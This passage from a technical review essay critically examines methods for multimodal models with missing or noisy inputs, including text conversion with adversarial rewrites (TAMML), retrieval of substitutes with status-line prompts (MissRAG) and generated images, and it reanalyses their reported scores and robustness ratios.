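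Adversarial prompting, which trains the classifier on misleading rewrites of the listings, is their answer to this problem. The formula for a rewrite is:

x_adv = LLM(x′, inst, label, T)

Here x′ is a copy of the listing that the system has randomly altered by paraphrasing it or inserting meaningless tokens, such as extra question marks. The instruction, inst, specifies the kind of damage, the label is the correct answer, and the temperature T controls how random the output is. For a dog that waited months for a home, the rewriter might leave out his age and emphasize his good looks. The classifier has to learn the correct answer from this misleading version.

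These rewrites make the training text more varied, which may stop the classifier from relying on a few stock phrases. But they cannot restore details missing from the caption, because the rewriter is given only the caption, not the photograph. If GPT-4-Vision's caption leaves out a dog's limp, every paraphrase of it will too.

As evidence that the conversion works, Tsai reports that the average distance between images and texts in the model's numerical space fell from 10.2 to 0.4 after summarizing. A common style should reduce the distance somewhat, but the distance would also shrink if all the summaries had come to resemble one another, which is the collapse the group wants to avoid. A better check would compare the distance between two different dogs with the distance between two descriptions of the same dog.

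### Filo and Jack Jack

Tsai and colleagues print two complete examples. One concerns a dog named Filo, whose full table lists his color as brown and his fur as short. The test removes these two columns but leaves his photograph intact. GPT-4-Vision describes the dog in the photograph as having "a light brown, short coat", and the summary includes this description, restoring the information missing from the table.

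This does repair the table, but the system as a whole had not lost the information, because the coat was visible in the photograph and the caption mentioned it before the language model wrote the summary. An encoder system that received the same photograph would also have had access to the coat. The example shows that overlapping inputs protect a system, which would be true of almost any design that uses all of them.

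The paper also lists Filo's health condition among the recovered details, but its own example contradicts this. The original table lists him as healthy. In the summary, he is still receiving treatment for his wounds, and the step-by-step reasoning includes a complaint that the profile gives no detailed information about his current health. Filo's vaccinations and the city where he lives are also missing from the summary. The test may have removed those columns too, or the summary may have left them out.

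The other dog, a Chihuahua called Jack Jack, has an intact table, but his profile is missing many words and the rest are out of order. The language model turns this into readable sentences about a recovering dog who needs special care for his skin and fur. Tsai and colleagues present this as a case where no other input could help, so the model had to rely on its general knowledge. However, the table lists a minor injury, and the words "recovering" and "special care" survive in the profile, so the model mostly arranged facts already in its input.

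The summary also adds an instruction for interested adopters to get in touch on WhatsApp, although WhatsApp appears nowhere in the printed input. This detail most likely came from the example summary in the prompt. A wrong contact method probably does not affect the prediction, but a medical system that worked the same way could copy a finding from the example patient into a real patient's record.

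The prompts are partly responsible for this fabrication. For a dataset of Airbnb homestays, Tsai's summary prompt includes an instruction not to invent anything. But the prompt for translating a photograph into the style of a table requires an entry for every column, including the rate at which the host answers booking inquiries. A photograph of a living room doesn't show that rate, so the model has to make up a number, which the classifier then receives in the same form as a real one.

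### Results with missing and damaged inputs

Besides PetFinder, Tsai and colleagues used Airbnb listings from Hawaii, where the task is to predict the price, and advertisements from the Russian site Avito, where the task is to predict whether the item will sell. Each dataset has text, images and a table. Tsai and colleagues list 13,453 examples for PetFinder, 12,184 for Airbnb and 7,000 for Avito.

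They compared text conversion with two multimodal models, Kosmos-2 and Flamingo, and with three ways of training an ordinary encoder system to be robust. The first adds random noise, and the second, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network. The third, projected gradient descent, shifts the input numbers in whatever direction most increases the model's error. The table shows averages over different combinations of missing inputs. Higher is better for PetFinder, and lower is better for the other two datasets.

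| Method | PetFinder accuracy | Airbnb error | Avito error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 0.302 | 0.320 | 0.050 |
| Flamingo | 0.310 | 0.318 | 0.051 |
| Training with noise | 0.323 | 0.319 | 0.049 |
| Training with dropout | 0.310 | 0.320 | 0.050 |
| Training with projected gradient descent | 0.330 | 0.308 | 0.048 |
| Text conversion | 0.362 | 0.309 | 0.047 |
| Text conversion with random variants | 0.370 | 0.310 | 0.047 |
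| Text conversion with adversarial variants | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.046 |

On PetFinder, text conversion clearly performs best, and most of its lead comes before the adversarial step. Without any variants, it scores 0.052 higher than Flamingo. Random variants add 0.008 and adversarial variants add another 0.008, for a total lead of 0.068. On Airbnb, text conversion alone is no better than the best conventional training, and only the adversarial variants put it slightly ahead.

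A gain of 0.008 could be noise. Tsai and colleagues averaged three runs but published no spread, and if a fifth of the PetFinder listings served as the test set, the sampling error of a single score would be about 0.009. But adversarial variants did at least slightly better than random ones on all three datasets, both with inputs missing and with inputs in a different order. This makes luck alone a less likely explanation, though the advantage is small.

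For the noise tests, the group added random noise to the photographs at five levels from 10% to 90%, and deleted 10% to 50% of the words in the texts and 10% to 90% of the columns in the tables. On PetFinder, they report drops of 11.3% for the full text system, 15.2% for robust training and 28.5% for the multimodal models. When they changed the order of the inputs, the full text system scored 0.397, Kosmos-2 and Flamingo scored 0.371 and 0.374, and the three conventionally trained systems scored between 0.296 and 0.313. The conventionally trained systems were bound to do poorly on this test because they require each input in a fixed place.

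Tsai and colleagues describe the scores between 0.296 and 0.313 as close to random guessing. By the same standard, Kosmos-2 and Flamingo were also close to random guessing with inputs missing, since they scored 0.302 and 0.310. The full text system scored only about seven or eight points above that level, so it predicted adoptions better than its rivals but still not well.

The comparison also favors text conversion in some ways. The three instructions for the adversarial rewriter (add noise, drop facts, change the order) match the three kinds of test. Training with noise or dropout also prepares a system for some of the tests, but none of the conventional methods included training on inputs in a changed order. In addition, the text system used GPT-4-Vision and Mixtral, while the multimodal models it was compared with were Flamingo, from 2022, and Kosmos-2, from 2023.

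Tsai and colleagues partly answer the complaint about GPT-4-Vision. Over 12 combinations of training and test inputs, their system averaged 0.307 with captions from GPT-4-Vision, 0.303 with BLIP-2, 0.299 with Kosmos-2 and 0.293 with Flamingo, so using a weaker captioning model lowers the score very little. These results don't show how well a strong multimodal model would do if it were given the photograph directly. Tsai and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which accepts images, but only as the language model inside the text pipeline, so we can't tell whether it needed the pipeline at all. The multimodal models of 2026 are also much stronger than GPT-4o.

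The paper's conclusion understates what text conversion achieved on its own. It describes conversion as less robust than robust training techniques and presents adversarial prompting as the cure, but in the published tables conversion was mostly more robust. Even without variants, it beat all three robust training methods on PetFinder and Avito when inputs were missing, and on all three datasets when the order of inputs changed. The only exception was Airbnb with missing inputs, where its error was 0.309 and the best robust training method's was 0.308.

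### Which part of the system helps

Tsai and colleagues also removed parts of their system on PetFinder. They call the summary and reasoning steps the alignment module.

| Version | Damaged inputs | Changed order | Missing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither alignment nor adversarial variants | 0.334 | 0.373 | 0.302 |
| Alignment only | 0.366 | 0.386 | 0.362 |
| Adversarial variants only | 0.373 | 0.383 | 0.363 |
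| Both | 0.403 | 0.397 | 0.378 |

Without the alignment module or the adversarial rewriter, the system scored 0.302 with missing inputs, the same as Kosmos-2. That version presumably still turned its inputs into text, because the rewriter needs text and can be added without the alignment module. If so, conversion alone provided no protection. The row labeled "text conversion" in the earlier table also includes the summaries and the reasoning, and those steps produced its good score.

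With missing inputs, the benefits of alignment and adversarial variants largely overlap, and either alone supplies about four fifths of the total gain. With damaged inputs, the gains add up almost exactly. Alignment adds 0.032, adversarial variants add 0.039, and the two together add 0.069. One explanation is that summaries clean up garbled text while adversarial training teaches the classifier to tolerate whatever garbling remains. When an input is entirely absent, there is nothing to clean up, so both parts can only help the classifier work from the other inputs.

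A better language model hardly improved the full system's score with missing inputs, which was 0.378 with Mixtral, 0.379 with GPT-3.5 and 0.381 with GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the method transfers between language models. The scores also suggest that the classifier, or how little a listing reveals about an animal's prospects, limited the system more than the language model did.

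### What the drop ratios measure

A system is usually called robust if it loses little of its own performance when conditions get worse. Tsai and colleagues' "Drop" ratios appear to measure this by giving the share of performance each method retains. With missing inputs, for example, the ratio is 0.900 for the full text system and 0.719 for Kosmos-2. If the ratios are retained shares, dividing each score by its ratio should give that method's score with complete inputs.

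| Method | Score with missing inputs | Printed ratio | Score ÷ ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 0.302 | 0.719 | 0.420 |
| Flamingo | 0.310 | 0.738 | 0.420 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.330 | 0.785 | 0.420 |
| Text conversion | 0.362 | 0.861 | 0.420 |
| With adversarial variants | 0.378 | 0.900 | 0.420 |

The result is 0.42 every time, and it is also 0.42 for the remaining PetFinder rows and the whole test with a changed order. Eight quite different systems would hardly all score exactly 0.42 with complete inputs, so every score must have been divided by a single reference value. The other datasets follow the same pattern, with a reference error of about 0.272 for Airbnb and 0.041 for Avito. One Airbnb ratio, printed as 0.871, does not fit and is probably a misprint for 0.971, which would.

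The ratios therefore contain no information beyond the scores. If Kosmos-2 had scored 0.31 with complete inputs, its true loss would be less than one point, but the printed ratio would still be 0.719. The claim that the text system dropped by 10% and the multimodal models by 26% or more means only that the text system scored higher with missing inputs. That may be all that matters for a practical choice between systems, but it isn't evidence that text conversion reduces the damage.

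The noise figures have a related problem. In the ablation, the full system scores 0.403 on damaged inputs, 4% below the reference of 0.42, but the reported drop is 11.3%. The larger figure may refer to the highest noise level and the smaller one to an average over all levels.

### How much each system loses

The TAMML tests in Tsai's dissertation include scores for complete inputs, so they allow a proper comparison. Each system was trained on all three inputs, then tested on either all of them or a subset. The tests compared TAMML with SDEdit, DDRM and Idinvert, three methods that use generative models to turn the vectors of the available inputs into vectors like those from training. The averages and losses below are calculated from the PetFinder scores.

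| Method | All three inputs | Two inputs left | One input left | Loss with one left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMML | 0.395 | 0.379 | 0.348 | 0.047 |
| SDEdit | 0.334 | 0.305 | 0.284 | 0.050 |
| DDRM | 0.304 | 0.289 | 0.280 | 0.024 |
| Idinvert | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.264 | 0.017 |

TAMML, the text-conversion method, has the highest score in every column, but missing inputs lower its score about as much as SDEdit's. DDRM and Idinvert lose less, though they started with scores too low to fall much further. On Airbnb, TAMML started with a much lower error than its rivals, but going from three inputs to one increased its average error by 0.158, compared with 0.154, 0.161 and 0.171 for the others.

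*Text-centric Alignment for Multi-Modality Learning* reports that in these tests TAMML's error was about 40.5% lower than SDEdit's on Airbnb and 62.5% lower on Avito. Most of this advantage existed before any input went missing.

The same data help explain why damaging a single input did so little harm in the dissertation, where the loss was between 0.003 and 0.012. TAMML lost only 0.013 to 0.018 when one input was removed completely. The photograph, the table and the profile each add so little to the other two that misreading one could hardly do much harm. Testing whether text conversion withstands a damaged photograph would require a task where the photograph is essential.

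One set of results does support the claim about robustness. Tsai used each of two multimodal models, Flamingo and Kosmos-2, both to write captions and to supply numerical vectors that represent the image. Classifiers trained on either the captions or the vectors were then tested with a text or a table in place of the image. On PetFinder, accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.12 after training on captions and by 0.10 to 0.21 after training on vectors. Captions did better in all six comparisons. Because the captions and vectors came from the same model, its quality cannot explain the difference.

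Converting inputs to text does seem to make it easier to move from one kind of input to another, probably because a classifier that has learned from sentences about brown dogs can make some use of any sentence about a brown dog, whatever its source. This advantage is narrower than general robustness to missing inputs. It applies when an unfamiliar kind of input replaces a familiar one, and much less when an input disappears and nothing replaces it.

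### Testing the claim of "no retraining"

Tsai presents text conversion as a way to handle missing and noisy inputs without retraining, and lists adversarial prompting among the techniques that work at inference time. But adversarial prompting needs the correct label, so it can't help with a new, unlabeled listing that is missing half its table.

That leaves the captions, summaries and reasoning, which feed into the trained classifier. Even the narrower claim, that this classifier needs no further training when the available inputs change, is not entirely clear. In one passage Tsai describes converting new inputs to the style of the training data, but in another the system converts the training data to the form of the test inputs. The classifier would then have to be retrained on the converted data.

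The dissertation also includes text-conversion classifiers trained on exactly the inputs available in the test. Comparing their PetFinder scores with those of the classifiers that weren't retrained gives an estimate of how much performance an operator loses by not retraining.

| Inputs available | Classifier trained on all three inputs | Classifier trained on these inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.338 | 0.394 |
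| Text | 0.349 | 0.382 |
| Photograph | 0.356 | 0.369 |
| Text and photograph | 0.378 | 0.400 |
| Text and table | 0.377 | 0.404 |
| Photograph and table | 0.382 | 0.408 |

With a photograph, a profile and a table as inputs, the system's accuracy was 0.395. With only the table, it fell to 0.338, but a classifier trained on tables alone scored 0.394, so almost all of the loss was avoidable. The photograph and profile had added almost nothing, and the original classifier did badly without them only because it had learned to depend on them. Converting inputs to text does not remove this dependence, which Sui and colleagues also found in encoder systems, where models trained on text alone did better without images than models trained on both. A difference in language models could account for part of the gap, because Tsai names Mixtral as the language model only for the scores in the middle column.

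A further test on PetFinder compares TAMML with a system that skips the text steps and with one retrained in the style of LanguageBind, a method that fits all encoders to a common text representation.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input, no text steps | 0.346 | 1.0× | No |
| TAMML | 0.355 | 3.2× | No |
| Retrained encoders | 0.382 | 1.0× | Yes |

Retraining gained 0.036 over direct input and TAMML gained 0.009, a quarter as much. TAMML also took 1.76 seconds per listing, compared with 0.25 seconds for direct input. Tsai considers this worthwhile, since retraining needs labeled examples for every combination of inputs and has to be repeated for each new kind of input. Someone without such examples may have no alternative to TAMML. But 0.009 is a small gain for seven times the wait, and much less than TAMML's lead over Kosmos-2 and Flamingo would suggest.

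### The cost when nothing is missing

In the dissertation's tests, text conversion outperformed an encoder system on intact photographs and text, although a system that handles failures well may do worse when every input is intact. With the same inputs in training and testing, text conversion scored 0.369 on photographs alone, compared with 0.273 for the encoder system, and 0.382 on text alone, compared with 0.352.

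Tables are the exception, as an encoder built for them scored 0.429 and text conversion scored 0.394. Tsai suggests that structured data may benefit from direct encoding. An encoder receives Filo's age as a number that it can compare with the other dogs' ages. The classifier in the text system receives the digits 78 in the middle of a sentence, or only the words "6-year-old" if the summary has rounded the age.

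The loss of 0.035 is about twice what TAMML lost when any one of its three inputs was missing. The score of 0.429 is also higher than any that text conversion reached on PetFinder in the dissertation's tests, from any combination of inputs. An adoption site whose tables always arrive intact would apparently predict better by encoding the table directly and ignoring the photograph and the profile. For a hospital, the counterpart of Filo's table is a sheet of laboratory values, and it may be safer to keep those as numbers and convert only the inputs that benefit from conversion.

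## The view that the model should be told what is missing and given a substitute

A hospital can also keep its X-rays as images and its laboratory values as numbers, and deal only with the missing input. When an X-ray is missing, the software could tell the model so, substitute a similar patient's X-ray, or do both. Neither step changes the model's weights. *MissRAG* (Pipoli, Saporita and colleagues, 2025) tested the two steps, separately and together, on models that take in sound and video.

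### What the models lost

The main tests cover ChatBridge, OneLLM and VideoLLaMA 2, three open models from 2023 and 2024. Their language models have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and all three use encoders for sound and video.

The experiments used five datasets. MUSIC-AVQA has questions about videos of musical performances, such as how many instruments are playing. VALOR-32K and CharadesEgo require a one-sentence description of a video. MOSI and MOSEI contain short clips of people giving opinions, and the model has to label each opinion positive, neutral or negative. Both also supply the speaker's words as text.

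MOSI and MOSEI allow all seven combinations of present and missing inputs. The datasets without text allow only three conditions: complete inputs, missing audio, and missing video. This gives 23 experiments per model. Pipoli and colleagues removed the chosen input from every test example.

The table gives the scores with no remedy applied. MUSIC-AVQA uses accuracy, and VALOR-32K uses CIDEr, which scores captions by the words and phrases they share with human-written ones.

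| Model | MUSIC-AVQA: complete | no audio | no video | VALOR-32K: complete | no audio | no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBridge | 43.87 | 41.80 | 27.25 | 20.22 | 18.36 | 4.30 |
| OneLLM | 49.86 | 48.89 | 39.48 | 26.40 | 20.41 | 3.34 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 79.94 | 77.20 | 59.57 | 22.40 | 19.36 | 7.02 |

Losing the video did far more harm than losing the audio. Without video, OneLLM retained 79% of its score on MUSIC-AVQA but only 13% on VALOR-32K, partly because the two benchmarks require different kinds of answers. As *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) explains, every answer in MUSIC-AVQA comes from a fixed list of 42, so a model without the video will still guess right fairly often. VALOR-32K requires captions, and a caption written without the video is unlikely to match the reference. VideoLLaMA 2 scored much higher on MUSIC-AVQA because it had seen data from that benchmark in training.

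### A status line and a borrowed video

The written prompt adds a status line, such as "Audio: Present; Video: Missing", to the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. It also adds an instruction to infer the missing input. If the video is missing, the model "must use audio data to infer a probable visual context".

The other remedy, retrieval, finds a substitute with ImageBind, a model that gives similar vectors to sounds, pictures and texts that belong together. The sound of a violin and a video of a violinist should end up close to each other. For a clip without video, retrieval works as follows:

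1. Before the test, ImageBind turns each video in the dataset's training set into a vector vᵢ.
2. At test time, it turns the clip's audio into a vector a.
3. The system computes the dot product a · vᵢ for every stored video. A higher value means a closer match.
4. It takes the k best matches (one, in the main tests), averages their tokens and puts the result where the missing video's tokens would have been.

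If the clip also has text, the system compares the text with the stored videos too and picks the best matches from both sets of scores. Missing text has no encoder tokens to average, so the system pastes in the retrieved sentences. The status line lists the substitute as a "Prototype", and the instruction tells the model that it is working with approximate data.

### How much of the loss came back

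Pipoli and colleagues tested each remedy alone on OneLLM. The recovered shares below, calculated from their scores, are for missing video.

| Remedy | MUSIC-AVQA | Recovered | VALOR-32K | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.48 | | 3.34 | |
| Prompt alone | 41.81 | 22% | 3.77 | 2% |
| Retrieval alone | 45.55 | 58% | 15.83 | 54% |
| Both | 46.66 | 69% | 16.57 | 57% |

Most of the improvement came from retrieval. The prompt almost completely failed on VALOR-32K, as one would expect, because a fixed sentence contains no information about the scene. A retrieved video at least shows the kind of scene that goes with the sound.

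The retrieved video still shows other people in another place. If the sound is a guitar, a caption based on another guitar video will mention a person playing a guitar, which will raise its CIDEr score. It may also mention a red shirt and a kitchen that were never in the missing video. The gain from 3.34 to 16.57 shows that the captions became more plausible, but CIDEr does not distinguish a plausible caption from one that is correct about this clip.

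The supplement to *MissRAG* adds two newer models, VITA and Qwen2.5-Omni, which makes five models to compare on missing video. The first percentage in each cell is the share recovered with both remedies. The percentage in brackets is the share left after subtracting any gain from the prompt on complete inputs.

| Model | MUSIC-AVQA | VALOR-32K | CharadesEgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBridge | 96% (82%) | 37% (34%) | 34% (30%) |
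| OneLLM | 69% (55%) | 57% (57%) | 51% (35%) |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 3% (3%) | 21% (20%) | 23% (19%) |
| VITA | 47% (47%) | 20% (19%) | 5% (5%) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 46% (27%) | 56% (−74%) | 26% (8%) |

The method helped every model on every test, but by very different amounts. VideoLLaMA 2 recovered almost nothing on MUSIC-AVQA, the one test it had trained on. Its training may already have covered what such performances usually look like, so a typical video added little. That would also explain why models not trained on the dataset gained more, though nobody has tested this.

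Qwen2.5-Omni's figure on VALOR-32K is negative because the prompt raised its caption score by 3.54 points with all inputs present but by only 1.53 points without video. This widened the gap between the two conditions from 2.72 points to 4.73.

The best evidence that the written prompt helps comes from tests with missing audio. On VALOR-32K, the prompt alone raised OneLLM's score from 20.41 to 23.79, recovering 56% of the loss, while its score on complete inputs barely changed. The soundtrack probably added little information to the picture, so most of this loss was avoidable.

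However, the comparison may overstate the prompt's benefit. The default system message describes the assistant as "combining visual and audio data", and in the printed examples this kind of wording stays in place when an input is missing. The model without a remedy therefore receives a false description of its inputs. Some of the gain may come from correcting that description, and a default message that mentioned no inputs might work nearly as well.

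### Gains with nothing missing

The sentiment tests show most clearly why the complete condition also needs the new prompt. The scores below are OneLLM's on the tests that separate the two remedies.

| Inputs supplied | MOSI: no remedy | prompt | both | MOSEI: no remedy | prompt | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 56.41 | 75.51 | | 40.09 | 61.56 | |
| Video and text | 48.54 | 68.66 | 76.09 | 30.82 | 48.12 | 59.18 |
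| Audio and text | 73.91 | 79.74 | 74.49 | 57.70 | 64.58 | 51.66 |
| Audio and video | 40.23 | 44.90 | 47.81 | 40.22 | 49.43 | 46.16 |
| Text only | 75.88 | 76.11 | 76.68 | 58.75 | 47.69 | 52.35 |
| Video only | 38.34 | 39.48 | 54.08 | 38.14 | 31.79 | 45.89 |
| Audio only | 41.69 | 42.72 | 45.48 | 46.10 | 41.73 | 47.66 |

When nothing was missing, the added prompt only told the model that the audio, video and text were all present, yet its MOSI score rose by 19.1 points. When the audio was missing, the prompt raised the score by 20.1 points. The gap between the complete and incomplete conditions shrank only from 7.9 points to 6.9, so about one point of the gain was compensation for the missing audio. The usual formula gives a recovered share of 256% because it compares the full 20.1-point gain with the original 7.9-point loss.

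The scoring rule may explain part of the 19-point gain from such an empty sentence. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the right label and neither of the other two. OneLLM's unprompted answers tend to ramble, and one printed example describes the speaker's clothes before guessing at her mood. Any addition to the prompt that makes the answers more direct could raise the score without improving the model's judgment. Pipoli and colleagues do not report how many answers were marked wrong because of their form.

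VideoLLaMA 2's results show that the scores can be very misleading. With only the audio, it scored 4.37% on MOSI (30 of the 686 test clips), while picking one of the three labels at random would score about 33%. A score that low suggests that the model kept repeating a rare label or seldom gave an answer the scoring rule could count. The full method raised the score to 23.34%, which is still below random guessing.

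### Three clips from MOSI

The supplement includes three clips that OneLLM labeled correctly with all inputs, incorrectly with one missing, and correctly again with the full method. The clips show very different kinds of success.

In one clip, a woman says, "But I do not take Ryan Reynolds seriously", and then swears about the film. With the audio missing, OneLLM described her as wearing headphones and seemingly enjoying the movie, and it labeled the sentiment positive. With borrowed audio and the new prompt, it answered "negative". The remedy was enough because it made the model use her words, which already contained the answer.

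Another speaker says only "He is average", and the correct label is positive. Her words alone don't make that clear, so the model needs her face or tone of voice. OneLLM answered "negative" when the video was missing and "positive" when given a video of somebody else instead. The substitute video can't show what this woman felt. The model may have used her voice, which was still available, but we can't distinguish that from a lucky guess.

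The last clip was missing its text, in which the speaker described how adults in the audience reacted to a film. The system substituted a sentence from another clip, "Because I just got really bored with it". OneLLM correctly labeled the clip negative, but probably because of the borrowed sentence, which expresses an opinion the speaker never gave. If the search had returned an enthusiastic sentence, the same process would have attributed enthusiasm to her. Across MOSI, the full method raised OneLLM's score when text was missing by only six to eight points, to less than 50%.

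### When a model does better with fewer inputs

Two models scored higher on MOSI without video and audio, although missing inputs are normally a problem. OneLLM scored 75.88 with text alone and 56.41 with all three inputs. The difference was larger for VideoLLaMA 2, which scored 74.34 with text alone and 25.80 with all three.

Pipoli and colleagues explain this by noting that text is the natural input of a language model, and that none of the three models had trained on tasks like this one, where the answer depends on combining words, face and voice. They also point to the general-purpose video encoders, which describe the scene as a whole, whereas specialized sentiment systems measure facial landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. Thirty tokens about a woman in a black shirt do little to explain her opinion of a film, and they give the language model irrelevant details to include in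 its output.

Supplying a substitute then removes the gain from leaving out audio and video. Adding borrowed audio and video to the text, without the new prompt, lowered OneLLM's MOSI score from 75.88 to 56.71, almost exactly its score with the real audio and video. The presence of the two inputs seems to have mattered more than their contents. Under the full method, VideoLLaMA 2's score with only text available fell from 74.34 to 40.52, the worst result in the main tests.

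The prompt can also do harm without retrieval. On MOSEI, it raised OneLLM's score in all three conditions with one input missing but lowered it in all three with two missing. The score fell by 11.1 points with text alone, 6.4 with video alone and 4.4 with audio alone. This might be because the model has more room to invent content when it is told to infer two inputs from one, though the same instruction did no harm on MOSI.

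The full method improved ChatBridge in 22 of the 23 experiments, OneLLM in 21 and VideoLLaMA 2 in 17. No input was missing in five of each model's experiments. In the other 18, the method improved ChatBridge in 17, OneLLM in 16 and VideoLLaMA 2 in 12.

Pipoli and colleagues blame the failures on the models. They argue that their method is meant to make a model behave as it would with complete inputs, so it lowers the score whenever the model does better with fewer. This diagnosis is fair, but it doesn't help an operator who has already installed the method. For such models, Pipoli and colleagues suggest using the prompt without retrieval. An operator would first have to test whether the model does better with all its inputs or with fewer. Even the prompt alone can lower the score, as it did for OneLLM on MOSEI with only text.

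Later evidence suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *OmniEval* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B either a video's audio alone or the audio with written captions of the images. The captions raised its score from 47.91 to 61.67. Raw video frames generally did not improve scores further in the models tested, and sometimes lowered them.

*OmniReasoning* (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, on questions that require reasoning over a video. The model answered 212 questions correctly only when it had both sound and picture. It missed another 77 with both inputs, although it could answer them from the sound alone or the picture alone. Removing an input would therefore still help on some questions, but nobody knows in advance which ones, and the model does clearly better overall with both.

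Removing an input helps more consistently when that input contradicts the others. *AVI-Bench* (2026) includes tasks that add misleading sound to a picture or a misleading picture to sound. Most models scored higher without the misleading input. On the benchmark's ordinary questions about sound and picture, models did much better with both. A borrowed video falls between these cases because it roughly fits the sound but can contradict it in any detail.

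### Wording, placement and the store of examples

Two smaller tests on OneLLM vary the prompt. One moves it from the system message to the user's message, and the other removes the instruction to infer the missing input, leaving only the status line.

| Version of the prompt | MUSIC-AVQA: complete | no audio | no video | VALOR-32K: complete | no audio | no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 49.86 | 48.89 | 39.48 | 26.40 | 20.41 | 3.34 |
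| Full prompt, system message | 51.32 | 51.72 | 41.81 | 26.42 | 23.79 | 3.77 |
| Full prompt, user's message | 49.27 | 48.68 | 41.02 | 27.30 | 23.00 | 3.58 |
| Status line only | 51.01 | 49.68 | 40.79 | 26.27 | 23.06 | 3.69 |

Putting the prompt in the system message worked better than putting it in the user's message in five of the six comparisons. In the user's message, the same prompt slightly lowered OneLLM's accuracy on MUSIC-AVQA, both when audio was missing and when nothing was missing.

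The status line alone accounted for over half of the prompt's gain on MUSIC-AVQA without video, and more than three quarters on VALOR-32K without audio. Asking the model to infer the missing input added another 0.1 to 2.0 points in every column. Because that gain is modest and the instruction encourages the model to imagine things it was not shown, a clinic might reasonably prefer the status line alone.

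Pipoli and colleagues publish no margins of error, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. Four of the sentiment scores also differ between the main results and the later tests, although the setup appears to be the same. For example, OneLLM's score on MOSI with the full method and no audio is 78.57 in one place and 76.09 in the other.

Using five retrieved examples instead of one had mixed effects. OneLLM's score on VALOR-32K rose from 16.57 to 17.49 without video but fell from 27.19 to 23.50 without audio. On MOSEI with only audio, its score fell from 47.66 to 31.90. In that case, the system averages five videos into a single set of tokens that corresponds to no real scene, and it also inserts the words of five other speakers.

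The method needs no training, but it needs a store of suitable examples. Pipoli and colleagues built the store for each dataset from that dataset's own training set, so for a test clip of a musical performance, the method could always draw on thousands of other musical performances. They also merged all five stores into one and found little change. On MUSIC-AVQA without video, the score went from 46.66 to 46.57. This is an easy test, because the merged store still contains the matching training set, and a good search will mostly pick the same videos as before. The setup is similar to a hospital that already has thousands of X-rays from its own patients. The results don't show whether the method would work for a hospital that has to borrow images from a different population.

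### Other ways to retrieve a substitute

Pipoli and colleagues (2025) present their work as the first use of retrieval for missing inputs. *Retrieval-Augmented Dynamic Prompt Tuning for Incomplete Multimodal Learning* (January 2025) makes a similar claim. Its system retrieves similar examples, uses them to help recover the missing input, and turns them into learned prompts suited to each case. Fitting those prompts requires training.

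*Borrowing Treasures from Neighbors* (2024) retrieved similar examples and gave them to the model as context for a new case. With only 1% of the usual training data, the method scored 6.1% higher on average than a strong recent baseline. It suits clinics that have a few labeled cases, but not those without any.

Systems built for a particular task do much better than a general model given a substitute video. *Retrieving to Recover* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 71.54% on MUSIC-AVQA across its missing-input settings, while OneLLM stays near 50% even when it is told what is missing and given a substitute. The paper compares its system with others designed to learn from incomplete inputs, so better retrieval does not account for the whole difference.

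In *OMG-Agent*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize retrieval as rigid because a fixed store cannot supply a combination it does not contain. If a clip has the sound of a violin in a swimming pool, the best match will be a violin in a concert hall or a pool without a violin. Generative models can combine the violin and the pool, but they invent details.

The system therefore uses both retrieval and generation. A multimodal language model writes a plan of what the missing input should contain, a search finds real examples that fit the plan, and a diffusion model, which creates data by gradually removing noise, produces the substitute. With 70% of inputs missing on MOSI, the system beat the best earlier method by 2.6 points. But the diffusion model, parts of the search and the final classifier all need training, so the result doesn't show how much the planning prompt could help on its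 own.

### Pictures generated from words

A generated picture is the obvious substitute when the store contains nothing similar. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, using 4,500 questions about photographs. They asked each question with the photograph, with a written description in its place, and with a picture that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from that description.

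| Input besides the question | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88.29% | 0.088 |
| Written description | 72.30% | 0.254 |
| Picture drawn from the description | 84.36% | 0.149 |

Calibration error is the average difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right. With the description, LLaVA-1.5 was wrong more often but stayed confident. The drawn picture restored 75% of the lost accuracy and more than half of the lost calibration.

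The picture cannot contain anything about the original photograph that the description lacked, so most of the 16 lost points must have been avoidable. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model depends on having an image in its input, regardless of what the image adds. Their finding also suggests that converting everything to text can hurt performance, at least when a system uses a model like this one without training a classifier on the descriptions.

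However, a captioning model wrote the description from the original photograph, so the test does not simulate a missing one. In the hospital, the method would work only if someone had described the X-ray before it was lost.

Kim and colleagues also tried it without any such description. They gave LLaVA-1.5 written exam questions that never had a picture, and asked Stable Diffusion to draw something helpful for each one. Accuracy rose from 39.77% to 40.05%. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, scored 53.87% on the same questions, so the pictures recovered 2% of the accuracy the model had lost by learning to use images. Drawing a picture and answering the question took 2.5 seconds. On the same questions, a small module that Kim and colleagues trained to supply image-like vectors raised accuracy to 62.23%.

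In *Knowledge Bridger*, Ke, He and colleagues (2025) report far larger recoveries from a method they call training-free. Qwen2-VL-7B, a multimodal language model, lists the objects or medical findings in the remaining input and arranges them in a graph of their relations. If an image is missing, the model uses the graph to write several descriptions of it, and an image generator turns them into pictures. If text is missing, the model writes it. The system scores each of five candidates by adding three measures of its similarity to the available input, and keeps the candidate with the highest score. One measure compares their graphs, and the other two compare their vectors from the models CLIP and BLIP.

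Ke and colleagues tested the method on labeling objects in photographs (COCO), film genres from posters and plot summaries (MM-IMDb), and medical findings from X-rays and reports (IU X-ray). The table shows F1 scores when 70% of examples have missing inputs. The supplement to *Knowledge Bridger* adds a test on detecting sarcasm from sound, picture and text, with 50% of examples incomplete.

| Test | Complete data | Missing data removed | Missing data generated | Recovered |
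|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 78.3 | 70.3 | 77.9 | 95% |
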